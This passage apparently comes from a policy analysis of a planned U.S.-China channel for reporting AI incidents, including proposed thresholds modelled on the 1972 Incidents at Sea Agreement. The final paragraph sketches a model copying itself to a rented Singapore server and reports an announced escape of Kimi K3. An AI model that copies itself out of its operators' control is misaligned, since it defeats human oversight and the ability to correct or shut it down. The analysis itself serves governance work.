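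The incident channel is the result most relevant to loss of control, but its basic rules were still unknown two days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not include who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Asia Society expects the wider talks to begin with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. It expects that lasting arrangements could take one or two years.

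Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal from the Shanghai conference that would fill some of the gaps. Its supporters modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted common procedures while remaining adversaries. China and the United States would agree on types of AI incident, a format for reports, and thresholds that separate a minor fault from an emergency. They could do this without adopting the same laws or trusting each other's intentions.

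Even a well-designed channel can pass on only what officials know. Suppose the Hangzhou company's model copies itself to a rented server in Singapore on a Friday evening. The engineers would have to notice, decide to report it, and reach a regulator who knew about the channel. But China has no binding rule that expressly requires them to report a loss of control, and the company might prefer to spend the weekend looking for the copy. So Beijing might first hear of the escape from abroad. In August, an American security firm announced Kimi K3's escape.
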